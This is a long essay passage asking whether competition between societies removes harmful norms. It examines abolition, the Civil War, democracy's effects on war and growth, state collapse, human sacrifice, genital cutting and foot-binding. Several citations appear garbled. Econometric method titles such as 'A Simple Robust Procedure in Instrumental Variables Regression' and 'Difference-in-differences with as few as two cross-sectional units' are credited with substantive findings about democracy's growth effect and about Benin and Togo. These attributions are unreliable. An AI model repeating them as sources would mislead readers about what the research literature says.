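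Ending the slave trade therefore cost Britain money. Britain used power it had gained in other ways to help spread abolition. If the strongest navy of the time had belonged to a country without a mass anti-slavery movement, its victories might have spread slavery instead. Britain's wealth also let it give up a considerable part of its income for sixty years and remain the leading naval power. Competition between societies was too weak to weed out a good norm that cost money, and where it is that weak, it will often fail to weed out bad norms that cost money too.

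### The American Civil War

The defeat of the Confederacy fits the weeding-out argument better. The states that seceded in 1860 and 1861 had about nine million people, including about three and a half million slaves. The other states had about 22 million people and roughly nine tenths of the country's manufacturing. Slavery may explain part of the gap, since planters put their wealth into slaves and land rather than factories, and most European immigrants settled in the free states.

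Slavery also weakened the Confederacy during the war, in the way Cohen's argument predicts. Hundreds of thousands of slaves escaped to the Union side, and about 180,000 black men, many of them former slaves, served in the Union army. The Confederate government refused to enlist slaves as soldiers until March 1865, a few weeks before its main army surrendered. A country that could trust all its inhabitants with rifles would have had many more soldiers.

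Yet slavery flourished in the United States, Cuba and Brazil until governments moved against it after 1860. In the American Civil War, the winner again suffered terrible losses, with about 360,000 Union soldiers dead. The Union went to war to hold the country together and only later made emancipation one of its aims. If the southern states had not seceded, slavery might well have lasted decades longer.

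The result of the American Civil War also depended on what other countries did. The historian David Eltis, quoted in The New York Review of Books, remarks that Britain could have done more for its national income by protecting an illegal slave trade into the American South and later recognising the Confederacy. It did neither. British help might have been enough for the Confederacy to win, and slavery would then have looked like a source of strength.

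The war shows that an institution can be profitable for its owners and still handicap their society in a long fight. Owners count only their own expenses and income, so they have little reason to consider the factories that nobody built or the soldiers whom the army could not recruit. This makes the second premise more plausible than the figures on plantation profits suggest, but it also explains why slaveholders saw no need to change before they lost.

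The slaves' resistance was probably more important in Brazil, the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery. In 1887 and 1888 thousands of slaves walked off the plantations of São Paulo, and army officers asked the government not to use soldiers to hunt down the runaways. Parliament ended slavery in May 1888. Slaves had been running away in Brazil for more than three centuries without ending slavery, but by 1888 they had many free allies and the planters had begun to hire European immigrants.

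It is also unclear how much abolition changed. Blake observes that after federal troops withdrew from the American South, many of the features that had made slavery repugnant came back under the Jim Crow segregation laws. Those laws lasted until the 1960s, by which time the United States had become the most powerful country in the world. The Civil War ended legal slavery, but many of the norms behind it survived without noticeably holding the country back.

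### Choosing where to live and whom to copy

Norms can also change without war, when people move to another society or copy it. The philosopher Hanno Sauer argues in *Moral Teleology* (2023) that such choices bias social change towards moral improvement, though he does not think improvement is inevitable or that history has a final goal.

Other animals also migrate and copy, but not to find a better life for their children. Even within a society, people tend to pass on rules that serve their interests and drop those that restrict them without any benefit, much as in Singh's subjective selection. Sauer concludes that satisfying human interests is one of the most important selection pressures on culture. He thinks morality is largely about satisfying those interests, so in his view moral values influence which norms spread.

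One of his examples is the German town of Magdeburg, where a community of Jewish and other traders received special privileges from the emperor in the tenth century. The town developed its own rules for civil administration, guilds and crime. It prospered, and over the following centuries more than 80 other towns copied its laws without having to be conquered. But we can't tell from the copying alone whether those towns admired the laws' fairness or only Magdeburg's prosperity.

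Sauer also thinks that societies have mostly moved in a coherent direction, towards treating everyone as an individual and an equal. They do not, he says, turn against discrimination and xenophobia while opposing democracy and embracing aggressive war. If norms drifted at random, we would expect such mixtures, with some societies becoming less tolerant as they became more democratic, and others becoming more peaceful as they became crueller.

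The historical evidence is mixed. In the late nineteenth century, France let all adult men vote while it was conquering much of West Africa and Indochina. British governments extended the vote at home while expanding an empire whose subjects had no say in it. Modern societies have also copied heavily from one another, especially from a few rich countries, so a hundred countries moving in the same direction provide far fewer than a hundred independent pieces of evidence. They may have been copying whichever countries were strongest at the time.

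People can put pressure on a bad norm by leaving. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in France in 1685, he also forbade ordinary Protestants to leave, but perhaps 200,000 of them left anyway. Many were skilled craftsmen or merchants, and England, the Dutch Republic and Prussia welcomed them. Persecution deprived France of some of its most productive people and strengthened its rivals. But France remained one of the strongest powers in Europe, and French Protestants had to wait about a century for legal toleration.

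Rulers who expect people to leave can also stop them from leaving. Russia's law code of 1649 tied peasants to the estates where they lived and removed the time limit on recovering those who fled. Serfdom lasted until 1861, and Russia became a great power in the meantime. The threat of exit can therefore make a society less free, because the more a landlord stands to lose when his workers leave, the more he gains from a law that keeps them where they are.

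Keeping people in is expensive, and it may only postpone the problem. East Germany lost more than two and a half million people to the West before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961. The state survived for another 28 years, but in 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, East Germans began to leave in large numbers again, and within months the government had lost control. Emigration helped bring down an oppressive system, but people who were middle-aged when the Wall went up spent much of the rest of their lives behind it.

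Sauer allows for such cases, accepting that societies can get locked into bad arrangements, that progress can reverse, and that some oppressive societies will always remain. But more open borders would not help infants, farm animals or people not yet born, who cannot choose another society. A rich country can also attack foreigners without becoming less attractive to live in. If selection responds to the interests of people who choose, it can favour a society that treats its members well while being ruthless to everyone else.

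### Do freer societies win wars?

If good treatment makes people more loyal and productive, societies that give their members more say should compete well. Democracy is the easiest form of good treatment to measure across many countries, although it is only one part of what makes a society just.

In *Democracies at War* (2002), the political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that democracies had won about three quarters of their wars since 1816. Democracies that started a war won 93 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for dictatorships. When another state attacked first, democracies won 63 per cent of the time and dictatorships 34 per cent.

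Reiter and Stam offer two main explanations. Elected leaders risk losing office if they lose a war, so they tend to start only wars they expect to win. Soldiers from democracies also fight better, with more initiative and better leadership. The second explanation is close to the idea that just treatment earns loyalty. The first has more to do with caution than strength, though a society that avoids hopeless wars is also more likely to survive.

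Other political scientists dispute the finding. In 2009, Alexander Downes reanalysed the data, including wars that ended in a draw and separating states that joined a war later from its original targets. Democracies were then no longer significantly more likely to win. The disagreement is hard to settle because there have been few large wars between states, and fewer still in which a democracy fought alone.

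Such studies can also count unjust societies as democracies. Standard historical ratings give the United States a high score for democracy in 1846, when it held millions of people in slavery and invaded Mexico. It won the war and took about half of Mexico's territory. A victory like this improves democracies' record in war, but it is hardly evidence that competition favours justice.

### Do freer societies grow richer?

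In the long run, wealth may matter more to a society's success than the quality of its soldiers. Wealth pays for armies, attracts migrants and makes neighbours want to copy the society that has it. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, is the best-known study of democracy's effect on wealth and covers 175 countries.

Becoming a democracy raised a country's income per person by about 21 per cent in the long run, according to a study by Acemoglu and colleagues. Many countries became democratic during an economic crisis, so a simple before-and-after comparison could mistake ordinary recovery for a benefit of democracy. The study dealt with this problem in several ways. It accounted for each country's earlier economic path, and it also used the fact that democracy tends to spread through a region in waves, which regional economic trends do not seem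 to explain. The different methods gave similar results.

*A Simple Robust Procedure in Instrumental Variables Regression* (2026) summarises the reasons they suggest, which include more investment and schooling, economic reform, better public services and less social unrest. Railton's argument would also lead us to expect less unrest, and more schooling means less wasted talent.

The estimate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so even on the original assumptions the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 35 per cent. *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (2026) reproduces the original result and then relaxes two of those assumptions: that countries would have followed parallel economic trends if none had changed its political system, and that all economies adjust to change in the same way. The estimated long-run benefit is then smaller and, though still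 positive, either statistically insignificant or only marginally significant.

The effect may also differ from country to country. Democracy can reassure investors by making a country more stable, but a change of political system can also deter them by creating uncertainty. *Difference-in-differences with as few as two cross-sectional units* (2024) compares the West African neighbours Benin and Togo, which had similar levels of democracy until 1990. Benin then became much more democratic, and its economy later did markedly better than Togo's. This is consistent with the view that democracy helps growth, but a single pair of countries cannot show what usually happens.

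The evidence suggests that democracy does not make countries poorer and probably makes them somewhat richer, which casts doubt on the cynical view that decent societies are bound to lose. But even a 21 per cent gain in income is a modest force of selection. The gain builds up over decades and then stops growing, and a dictatorship with the same starting income and a quarter more people would still have the larger economy. Population, geography and alliances can easily outweigh this gain.

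### Which wrongs are costly?

These arguments apply best to wrongs that waste the talents or loyalty of people who have some power. That power may come from scarce skills, weapons, numbers and the ability to organise, or being able to leave. A society weakens itself in this way when it persecutes a minority of skilled craftsmen, or when it tries to fight a long war while much of its population hopes the other side will win.

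The same wrong can begin to weaken a society when its victims gain power. Slaves in the American South had little hope of a successful revolt in 1850, but once a hostile army was nearby, they could escape to it and fight. Slavery was just as wrong in the decades before, when slaveholders faced no comparable selection pressure against it.

The arguments of Railton, Cohen and Sauer give us little reason to expect unjust norms to be corrected when the victims have no power and no powerful allies. And some wrongs make a society stronger. A state that pays its soldiers well, educates its citizens and lets them vote can still seize its neighbours' land, and none of these arguments implies that it will lose.

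## Do societies collapse because their norms are bad?

Collapse is the rapid loss of a state's or institution's power and organisation. It is much harsher than losing wealth, people or wars, after which a society can carry on much as before. If bad norms often cause collapse, even rulers who face no other pressure have a reason to change those norms, and survivors might learn which norms to avoid.

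### Do states weaken with age?

Historians have long compared states to living things that grow old and die. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023) tested the comparison on 324 premodern states using survival analysis, which estimates how likely something is to end soon, given how long it has lasted. The risk that a state would end rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off.

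They found the same pattern in 291 states and other political units from Seshat, the databank that Turchin's team used. Luke Kemp, a societal collapse researcher who took part in the work, says in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that the pattern remained when the researchers excluded dynasties, which often end because the ruling family quarrels over succession.

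An earlier study of 42 empires by Samuel Arbesman had found no ageing at all, since an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, reached the same conclusion with 168 empires. If the risk is the same every year, the chance that an empire lasts at least t years is

P(T ≥ t) = e^(−t/τ),

where τ is the average lifetime. The average in Ciliberti's data was 298 years. The formula then predicts that half of the empires should last at least 207 years, and the actual figure was 210. On this account, an empire that has already lasted three centuries can expect to last about three more.

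The two results conflict, and it is not clear which is right. Scheffer's team had more cases, but the databases also define states differently. Ciliberti's counts the Roman and Byzantine empires as one state and every Chinese dynasty as a separate one. A test on 168 empires could also miss a modest rise in risk during the early years, especially as Ciliberti fitted the curve to the same data he then tested it on.

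In these databases, a state's "end" is often much less than a collapse. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, Kemp (2024) explains that an entry may end with the loss of government and economic life, or only with a coup that put a new family on the throne. Rome's change from a republic to an empire also counts as an end. The dataset does not record causes, so it cannot show how many states fell because of their norms.

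A risk of collapse that rises with a state's age is not by itself evidence of bad norms either. A norm that stays the same from a state's founding to its fall cannot alone explain why the state is in more danger in its second century than in its first. The harm would have to build up, as it might if landowners took a little more from their tenants in each generation. A constant risk would not rule out bad norms, because they could raise the risk equally in every year.

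If some states had lasting norms that made them much more likely to fall, those states would tend to disappear early, and the average risk among the survivors would decrease with age. Neither Scheffer's team nor Ciliberti found such a decrease, which suggests indirectly that lasting differences between states, in norms or anything else, did not have a very large effect on survival. But such an effect could be hidden if each state's own risk rises as it ages, and the levelling off of average risk after two centuries may be a sign of it.

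### Kemp's case against powerful states

Kemp (2025) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that the harm does build up. He uses "Goliath" for a set of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour. Kemp says in Wismayer's profile of him, *Humanity's Endgame*, that Goliaths grow where rulers can seize and store food such as grain, where a few people can control the best weapons, and where the population cannot easily leave.

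In Kemp's view, people at the top then compete for wealth and status and take more from everyone else. Corruption and infighting spread, and ordinary people become poorer and have less reason to support the state. Eventually a drought or an invasion that the state could once have survived brings it down. This resembles Railton's account of discontent, except that the rulers do not make concessions in time. *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* describes a simple mathematical model in which inequality grows while a state seems stable, then falls in large upheavals that can destroy the state. The model shows that such a process is possible, but not that it brought down any particular state.

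One of Kemp's main examples is Cahokia, a city near the Mississippi that had 10,000 to 15,000 people around 1050. Archaeologists found 272 people buried in one of its mounds, many of them victims of ritual killing, including dozens of young women. People began to leave a few decades after the city's peak. Half had gone within fifty years, and just over a century later the city and a large area around it were empty. Native Americans of the region have no stories about Cahokia, and Kemp suspects their ancestors chose to forget it.

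If he is right, Cahokia is close to the kind of case that would support the weeding-out argument, because people abandoned a society with a terrible norm and did not rebuild it. But its people left no writing, and archaeologists have also suggested that they left because of floods and droughts. The sacrifices may have driven people away, or people may have put up with them until the harvests failed.

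Kemp also argues that many ordinary people were better off after a collapse. Somalia's government fell in 1991. A decade later, deaths in childbirth were down by 30 per cent and infant deaths by 24 per cent, and on most measures Somalia had improved even relative to its neighbours. After Egypt's Old Kingdom broke up around 2180 BC, commoners' tombs became richer and more numerous. A later Egyptian text describes the period as a catastrophe, but many of its complaints are that poor people now own beds and that servants speak freely.

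The comparison for Somalia leaves out the years in between. A famine in 1991 and 1992, which the civil war made much worse, killed more than 200,000 people, whose deaths do not appear in statistics about the survivors' health ten years later. Even where most people did gain, their gains show that the old government was bad for them, not that it fell for that reason, since a cruel dictator can lose power because a rival has better weapons.

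Reviewers have questioned how much inequality can explain. The economist Paul Seabright, in *Messy versus Tidy* (Dublin Review of Books, 2026), finds Kemp persuasive on the conditions in which states arise but inconsistent elsewhere. For example, Kemp says that corruption tends to grow over time, but a few sentences later he says that premodern states, with their weak bureaucracies, offered more opportunities for it. This matters because growing corruption is supposed to be one reason old states are fragile. Stephen Riggins, reviewing *Goliath's Curse* in Peace Magazine (2026), writes that Kemp surely exaggerates the harm inequality does and says little about the cultural achievements that gave people's lives meaning.

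Archaeological evidence on inequality offers Kemp little support. *Housing inequality and settlement persistence are associated across the archaeological record* (Lawrence, Bogaard and colleagues, 2025) used differences in house size to measure inequality in settlements from the last 10,000 years. More unequal settlements lasted slightly longer. Lawrence and colleagues do not think inequality was the cause, since large places at the centre of big networks tended to be both unequal and long-lived. They also found that inequality at a given moment was a very poor predictor of how much longer people would stay. A town can outlast several states, so these results do not refute Kemp, but they make it harder to believe that inequality reliably destroys the most unequal places.

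### Costly solutions, drought and conquest

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter offers a rival explanation that doesn't depend on anyone behaving badly. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), he argues that societies deal with problems by becoming more complex, for example by adding officials, soldiers, canals or laws. The early additions bring large benefits, but later ones take more resources and achieve less, until a society uses most of what it has just to maintain itself. It then has no reserves for the next emergency, and many of its members would be better off if it collapsed.

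Rome fits this account fairly well. While the empire was expanding, plunder paid for its wars. Once the conquests stopped, the government had to pay for garrisons and officials out of each year's harvest. Emperors made up the shortfall by putting less silver in the coins, which were almost pure silver under Augustus but less than 5 per cent by about 270. Later emperors enlarged the army and raised taxes, and some farmers abandoned their land.

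Tainter and Kemp would both expect an old state to have high taxes and resentful peasants. But in Tainter's account, a fair state develops the same problems, because a canal needs repairs whether or not its builders were just. If he is right, collapse is mainly evidence that a society took a lot of resources to run.

Many states also fell to events they did not cause. Scheffer's team accepts that conquest, coups, earthquakes and droughts finish states off, but Tim Kohler, an archaeologist on the team, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* that such disasters are often just triggers, whose effect depends on conditions inside a society. Ciliberti gives outside shocks a larger role. He found that empires which lasted less than three centuries typically stayed near their largest size until the end, using the number of modern countries an empire covered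 as a rough measure. This suggests that a sudden blow, such as a massive invasion, brought them down, though a state can also be weak for decades without losing territory.

Whether a state is conquered depends on its neighbours as well as on the state itself. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer model of the Old World in which about 30 per cent of states collapse from within, because too many members of the elite compete for too few positions. Growing rivals annex the rest. These proportions come from a simulation and may be far from the real ones, but if rivals did annex most states, a state's fate depended heavily on its neighbours.

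Around 1200 BC, drought, invasion and the breakdown of trade hit much of the eastern Mediterranean. The Hittite empire and the Mycenaean palaces of Greece fell, while Egypt and Assyria survived. If better norms help states survive, the states that had them should more often come through a shared disaster like this one, but it is hard to see any moral difference that would explain which states survived. Assyria's kings later deported whole populations and decorated their palaces with scenes of the cities they had destroyed.

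### Well-governed states fall too

The most direct way to test whether bad norms shorten a state's life is to compare well-governed states with badly governed ones. *Moral Collapse and State Failure* (Blanton, Feinman and colleagues, 2020) does this for 30 premodern states, scoring each on whether it taxed people fairly, provided public goods such as roads and food stores, listened to complaints, and limited what its rulers could do.

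The better-governed states kept their main policies going for an average of 166 years and the more authoritarian ones for 152, a difference that was not statistically significant. Good government brought benefits, including more trade, better food supplies and fewer revolts. But when the better-governed states fell, the collapse was usually more severe, with shrinking populations and ruined farms, whereas the end of an authoritarian regime often changed little outside the ruling circle.

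Blanton and colleagues think this happened because good government depends on trust. People who pay taxes in return for granaries and honest courts may stop paying when the ruler breaks the bargain. A despot who lives off his own mines and estates depends less on his subjects' trust. In Mughal India, the emperor Akbar protected every religion and appointed Hindus to high office. His great-grandson Aurangzeb taxed Hindus more heavily than Muslims and approved the destruction of new temples. Revolts followed, and by the middle of the eighteenth century the empire was too weak to resist the English East India Company.

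This is some of the best evidence that a change for the worse can bring down a state. But the collapse may correct little, since the people who had suffered under Aurangzeb's successors then came under the rule of a foreign trading company. Someone who judged states only by how badly they collapsed might also conclude that good government is dangerous.

The scores leave out much that matters morally. The Roman Empire of the first two centuries AD scored well because it built roads, supplied cities with water and restrained corrupt governors. According to Kemp, it was also the largest slave system in history.

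### Which norm was to blame?

A state has thousands of norms when it collapses, so it is hard to tell which of them, if any, contributed. In 1984 the German historian Alexander Demandt listed 210 explanations that writers had given for the fall of Rome. Another study is unlikely to settle which of them is right, because the western empire fell only once and nobody can rerun its history without slavery or with lower taxes.

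Comparing many states would help, but it takes a surprisingly large number of them. Suppose that half of all states have some bad norm, that the norm multiplies the yearly risk of ending by r, and that the states are otherwise alike. A standard formula from medical statistics gives the number of endings that researchers would need to observe to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect:

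number of endings ≈ 31 / (ln r)².

If the norm raises the yearly risk by a fifth, it cuts the average life of a state from 300 years to 250, which is a serious handicap. Detecting it would take about 940 states, more than twice the roughly 440 in Kemp's dataset. If the norm doubles the risk, about 65 states are enough. With the 30 states that Blanton and colleagues studied, researchers could expect to detect only a norm that nearly tripled the risk. Their finding therefore rules out an enormous advantage for good government, but the advantage could still be large enough to be useful.

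Real states also provide less evidence than the formula assumes. They copy norms from one another, as do the modern countries that Sauer discusses, so they are not independent trials. Norms also occur together. If slaveholding states tended to fight more wars, researchers might be unable to tell whether slavery or war had made them collapse sooner.

When nearly every society shares a norm, we can't compare societies that have it with societies that don't. Almost every large ancient state allowed slavery, including the states that fell, the states that conquered them and the ones that lasted a thousand years. A Roman who studied all of them would have found no sign that slavery was a mistake.

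### What survived the fall of Rome

Even if slavery helped to destroy the western Roman Empire, it survived the empire's end in 476. Kemp points out that much of Roman culture lived on under the Germanic kings who took over. The Roman treatment of slaves lived on too. The law code of the Franks, from about 500, set fines for stealing slaves as it did for stealing livestock. In Spain in 702, the Visigothic king Egica complained that runaway slaves were hiding in almost every town and village, and threatened to flog inhabitants who failed to search for them.

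Britain is an even clearer case because its collapse was so thorough. A woman born in Roman Britain in 360 could have grown up in a prosperous town, used coins and spoken Latin. By the time she was sixty, Kemp writes, the large towns, the coins and the Roman soldiers had all gone. Yet when William the Conqueror's officials surveyed England in 1086, more than 650 years later, about a tenth of the people they recorded were slaves. Slavery died out in England over the following century or so, as the Church condemned the slave trade and lords found it more convenient to give workers small plots in return for labour, though most of those workers were still not free to leave.

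Roman slave law lasted even longer. The *Siete Partidas*, a thirteenth-century Spanish code, borrowed heavily from it, and Spain later applied that code to slaves in its American colonies.

Christian rulers ended some of Rome's other cruelties before the western empire fell, while the state still had the power to do so. Constantine is said to have abolished crucifixion in the fourth century, and gladiator fights seem to have died out in the first half of the fifth.

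Whether a norm survives a collapse depends more on who enforces it than on how wrong it is. Norms that depend on a working central government are the most likely to disappear. Cahokia's mass sacrifices needed a ruling class that could collect dozens of victims at a time, and they ended when that class lost its city. Coinage, public granaries and honest courts also need a government, so collapse tends to destroy them too. Slavery can continue with little more than armed masters and neighbours who return runaways.

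### What survivors learn

Survivors could still make up for this if they worked out what had gone wrong and changed it themselves. But people usually explain a disaster with beliefs they already hold. After the Goths sacked Rome in 410, pagans blamed the Christians for abandoning the old gods. Augustine wrote *The City of God* partly to answer them. A generation later, the priest Salvian blamed the Romans' own sins. One was their love of the theatre. Another was that rich men shifted their taxes onto the poor, which a modern historian might take seriously as a cause.

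The people who write the explanations also have interests to protect. The Egyptian lament over talkative servants comes from the literate elite, who lost the most when the Old Kingdom broke up. Rulers who took its advice would have concluded that the kingdom had controlled its poor too little.

Germans drew very different lessons from their defeats in the two world wars. After 1918, many believed that socialists and Jews had betrayed an undefeated army, and this falsehood helped bring the Nazis to power. After 1945, the Allies occupied the whole country, put its leaders on trial and publicised what had happened in the camps. Even then, about half of the Germans surveyed by the American occupation authorities said that Nazism had been a good idea badly carried out. Wider rejection took decades of trials, teaching and argument between generations. Defeat removed the people who enforced Nazi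 norms, but Germans needed much more evidence than the defeat itself to see what had been wrong with those norms.

A collapse can reveal an error in a single norm if the norm greatly raises the risk of collapse and there are similar states without it for comparison. Otherwise, people need to be able to see how the norm did the damage. The defeat of the Confederacy came closer to this than most collapses, because anyone could see slaves escaping to the Union army and returning as soldiers. The damage a norm does is rarely so visible, so most collapses give survivors a reason to re-examine their norms, but survivors need other evidence to decide which ones were wrong.

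## Which harmful norms has selection kept or spread?

Many harmful norms never come close to destroying a society, and some last because they benefit somebody. Human sacrifice, female genital cutting and foot-binding all lasted for many centuries. The victims had little say, and the people who did usually had something to gain by continuing the practice or something to lose by being the first to stop.

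### Human sacrifice and inherited rank

Speakers of Austronesian languages descend from seafarers who left Taiwan and settled islands as far apart as Madagascar and Easter Island. Many of these peoples practised human sacrifice, for example when a chief died, an epidemic broke out or somebody broke a taboo. The victims were usually slaves or others of low status, and priests and chiefs gave the orders. *Ritual slaughter* (The Conversation, 2016) reports that a person in Hawaii who had broken a major taboo could offer a slave's life instead of his own, if he could afford a slave.

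Anthropologists had long suspected that ritual human sacrifice helped rulers keep power by frightening everyone else. *Ritual human sacrifice promoted and sustained the evolution of stratified societies* (Watts, Sheehan and colleagues, 2016) tested this idea on 93 Austronesian cultures, using records of how they lived before colonial rule and the major world religions changed them. Forty of the cultures had practised human sacrifice. The Max Planck Society's *The dark side of religion* gives the number at each level of stratification, the division of a society into hereditary classes of unequal wealth and status.

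| Stratification | Cultures with human sacrifice | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none | 5 of 20 | 25% |
| Moderate | 17 of 46 | 37% |
| High | 18 of 27 | 67% |

These figures cannot show whether sacrifice supported the class system or the class system produced sacrifice. Related cultures are also not independent cases, since two islands may share a ritual only because their common ancestors performed it. Watts and his colleagues therefore placed the 93 cultures on a family tree of their languages and estimated how often sacrifice and stratification had appeared and disappeared along its branches. They then compared models in which the two changed independently with models in which having one altered the chance of gaining or losing the other.

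The evidence strongly favoured a link. Unequal societies that practised sacrifice were less likely to become egalitarian again, and more likely to develop classes fixed strictly by birth. Watts and colleagues think sacrifice helped to cause these strict class systems, mainly because it tended to come before them.

The reliability of this result depends on how well the language tree can be used to infer what past societies were like. If related cultures do not resemble one another in some trait, we can infer little about whether their ancestors had it. *Kava consumption and the rise of sociopolitical complexity in Oceania* (2026) reports that stratification follows the Austronesian language tree only weakly, with a score of 0.13 on a scale where 0 means that the tree explains nothing. But *The uses and abuses of tree thinking in cultural evolution* (2021) describes an earlier reconstruction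 of political organisation on an Austronesian tree that agreed well with the archaeology. The team may also have measured something broader than human sacrifice. The anthropologist Michael Winkelman, quoted in Scientific American's *How Human Sacrifice Propped Up the Social Order*, suspects that it was socially approved killing in general.

Even if Watts and his colleagues are right, they have shown that human sacrifice made inequality last, not that it helped a society survive or defeat its rivals. Safranski, in *Turchin on Human Sacrifice and Society*, quotes a rival explanation from Turchin, in which war made early societies large and hierarchical, and their rulers then abused the power this gave them. Their subjects had little reason to cooperate, so these states were prone to rebellion and conquest, and less unequal societies eventually replaced them. On this view, sacrifice was a harmful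 side effect that competition later removed, as the weeding-out argument predicts.

Turchin points out that Hawaii, the most complex society in the sample, had chiefdoms of at most about 100,000 people, while the largest empires of Europe, Asia and Africa had tens of millions. If human sacrifice stabilised hierarchies of every size, it should have been common in those empires too. Safranski answers that the Aztecs, with at least five million subjects, and the Carthaginians still practised it when they were conquered.

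Rome is a difficult case for both sides. The Romans buried two Gauls and two Greeks alive in 216 BC, during their war with Hannibal. They banned human sacrifice only in 97 BC, half a century after they had destroyed Carthage, and by then they were already the dominant power in the Mediterranean. But they performed it so rarely that it probably did little to help or hinder their rise.

### Genital cutting and the price of being different

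A harmful norm can also survive because each family is better off following it as long as most other families do. More than 200 million women and girls alive today have undergone genital cutting, which removes part or all of the external genitals, or otherwise injures them, for no medical reason. It can cause severe pain, infection and dangerous complications in childbirth. The mothers who arrange it generally love their daughters and want them to marry well.

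The anthropologists Janet Howard and Mhairi Gibson used national health surveys from Burkina Faso, Ivory Coast, Mali, Nigeria and Senegal to test whether following the local custom on female genital cutting affected how many surviving children a woman had at age 40. Cut women had more surviving children than uncut women in ethnic groups where most women were cut, and fewer in groups where cutting was uncommon.

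Biologists call such an advantage frequency-dependent because it depends on how many others do the same. Howard and Gibson suggest that women who conform find husbands more easily and have more resources for raising children. *Fitness consequences of a socially learned behaviour* (2017), their own account of the study, stresses that evolutionary fitness means only a person's genetic contribution to later generations, and they do not claim that cutting is good for anyone's health.

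The evolutionary benefit is unproven, according to a critique in The Conversation. Differences in health care or disease might explain why some women had more surviving children. The surveys also left out women who had died in childbirth, a serious gap in countries where such deaths were common. Mali still had 1,100 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births in 1990. If cutting made childbirth more deadly, a survey of survivors would understate the harm it did. Five countries are also too few for the statistical method, according to the critique, because statisticians recommend at least 15.

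Later research supports part of the explanation. *Abandoning female genital mutilation/cutting (FGMC) is an emerging but costly parental investment* (Gibson, Gurmu and colleagues, 2023) examines the first marriages of 358 women among the Arsi Oromo, a farming and herding people in Ethiopia. Cut women married earlier, and their parents spent less on the dowry, the household goods and animals that a bride takes with her. Grooms' families did not pay more for cut brides, contrary to what some economists had assumed. They paid more for brides who had been to school, especially for four years or more, so schooling may give parents who refuse to have a daughter cut another way to improve her prospects.

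If Howard and Gibson are right, the advantage is between families and need not help or harm whole societies. It preserves cutting in one ethnic group and its absence in the next, so contact between the two need not change either. Their account also suggests a tipping point. Nature Middle East (2017) reports that cutting already seemed to be declining in groups where fewer than half of women were cut, and that Howard and Gibson expect the same wherever campaigners can bring the share below half.

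### Foot-binding: marriage or work?

Foot-binding lasted about a thousand years in China. When a girl was around six, her mother or another relative bent her smaller toes under the sole, forced the sole towards the heel, and wrapped the foot tightly to keep it about four inches long. According to *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie 1996), the first six to ten years were extremely painful, and perhaps one girl in ten died. By 1835 the custom affected 50 to 80 per cent of Chinese women, depending on the place.

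Chinese footbinding survived conquest by a people who did not practise it. The Manchus took Peking in 1644 and went on to conquer the rest of China. They banned footbinding in 1665 and threatened severe penalties, but the ban failed entirely, and the Chinese kept the worse norm for another two and a half centuries. The Manchus did make Chinese men shave their foreheads and wear their hair in a long plait, but that rule was easier to enforce because a soldier could check a man's head in the street, whereas families bound feet at home.

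Mackie, a political scientist, explains the persistence of footbinding as a convention, like driving on the left. Each family binds its daughter's feet because it expects other families to want brides with bound feet. Suppose a marriage is worth 2 to each family if the bride's feet are natural and only 1 if they are bound, since binding damages her health. A family without a match gets 0. If every family with a son insists on bound feet, a girl's parents get 1 by binding and 0 by refusing, so they bind, even though everyone would be better off if nobody did.

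Now suppose that a share q of the families with sons will accept only natural feet. Leaving a daughter's feet alone is then worth 2q on average, and binding them is worth 1 − q. Parents do better to stop when

2q > 1 − q, or q > 1/3.

The figures are invented, but they show how a custom can be stable for centuries and then vanish quickly. A minority giving it up can be enough to make the rest follow, and the minority can be local, because parents care only about the families their daughter might marry into.

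Reformers created such minorities. In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members promised to leave their daughters' feet unbound and to keep their sons from marrying women with bound feet, so every family that joined brought the others possible husbands or wives. A Chinese society founded in Shanghai in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural district south of Peking, 99 per cent of girls had bound feet in 1889, 94 per cent in 1899 and none in 1919.

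Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips (2018), in *Economic correlates of footbinding*, give a different explanation. In interviews with about 7,500 mostly rural women from twelve inland provinces, all born before 1943, they found that girls who spun, wove or made other goods for sale were more likely to have had their feet bound. Bossen and Gates, in *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, also connect binding with girls' work. A girl who could not run about was easier to keep at a spinning wheel, and her thread brought in money. On this account, parents stopped binding when cheap factory cloth made home spinning unprofitable, which happened at different times in different places as railways and better roads arrived.

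The interviews raise problems for the marriage account. Earlier research on the same women found that, for most of them, binding made no significant difference to whether they married or whether they married into a richer family. The custom ended even though women still believed that it helped. Women who had heard of a government ban as girls were no more or less likely to have had their feet bound.

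But the economic effect was modest. Girls who made goods for sale were 1.24 times as likely to have bound feet in eleven of the provinces, and 1.05 times as likely in Sichuan. The result for the eleven provinces was no longer significant after an additional statistical check. Whether a girl's mother had bound feet was a much stronger predictor, as we would expect if families were following a custom, though a mother also had to know how to do the binding. The interviews also leave out the coast and the big cities, where binding ended first and the campaigns against it were strongest.

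Other research finds a role for both marriage and work. *The Shaping of a Gender Norm* (Fan and Wu, 2023) found more foot-binding where men had better chances of rising in society, which made a good match worth competing for, and less where families lost more by giving up women's labour. In Taiwan, then a Japanese colony, the share of adult women with bound feet fell from 68 per cent in 1905 to 11 per cent in 1920, according to *What led to the demise of foot binding*. Early official campaigns discouraged parents from binding their daughters' feet, but women whose feet were already bound kept them that way. *Sweet Unbinding* (Cheng, Fan and Wu, 2021) links the later decline to the growth of sugar-cane farming, which increased demand for women's labour. The colonial government also banned binding in 1915, so the law may explain part of the decline.

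Competition between societies did play an indirect part in the Chinese campaign. In 1898, three years after Japan had defeated China, the reformer Kang Youwei helped persuade the emperor to ban foot-binding. He argued that the practice shamed China before the West and held it back in competition with other nations by reducing the work women could do. The court soon withdrew the ban but restored it in 1905. Kang was at least partly wrong about the economics, since girls with bound feet spun as much cotton as other girls, but his wish to strengthen China still led him to support a good change.

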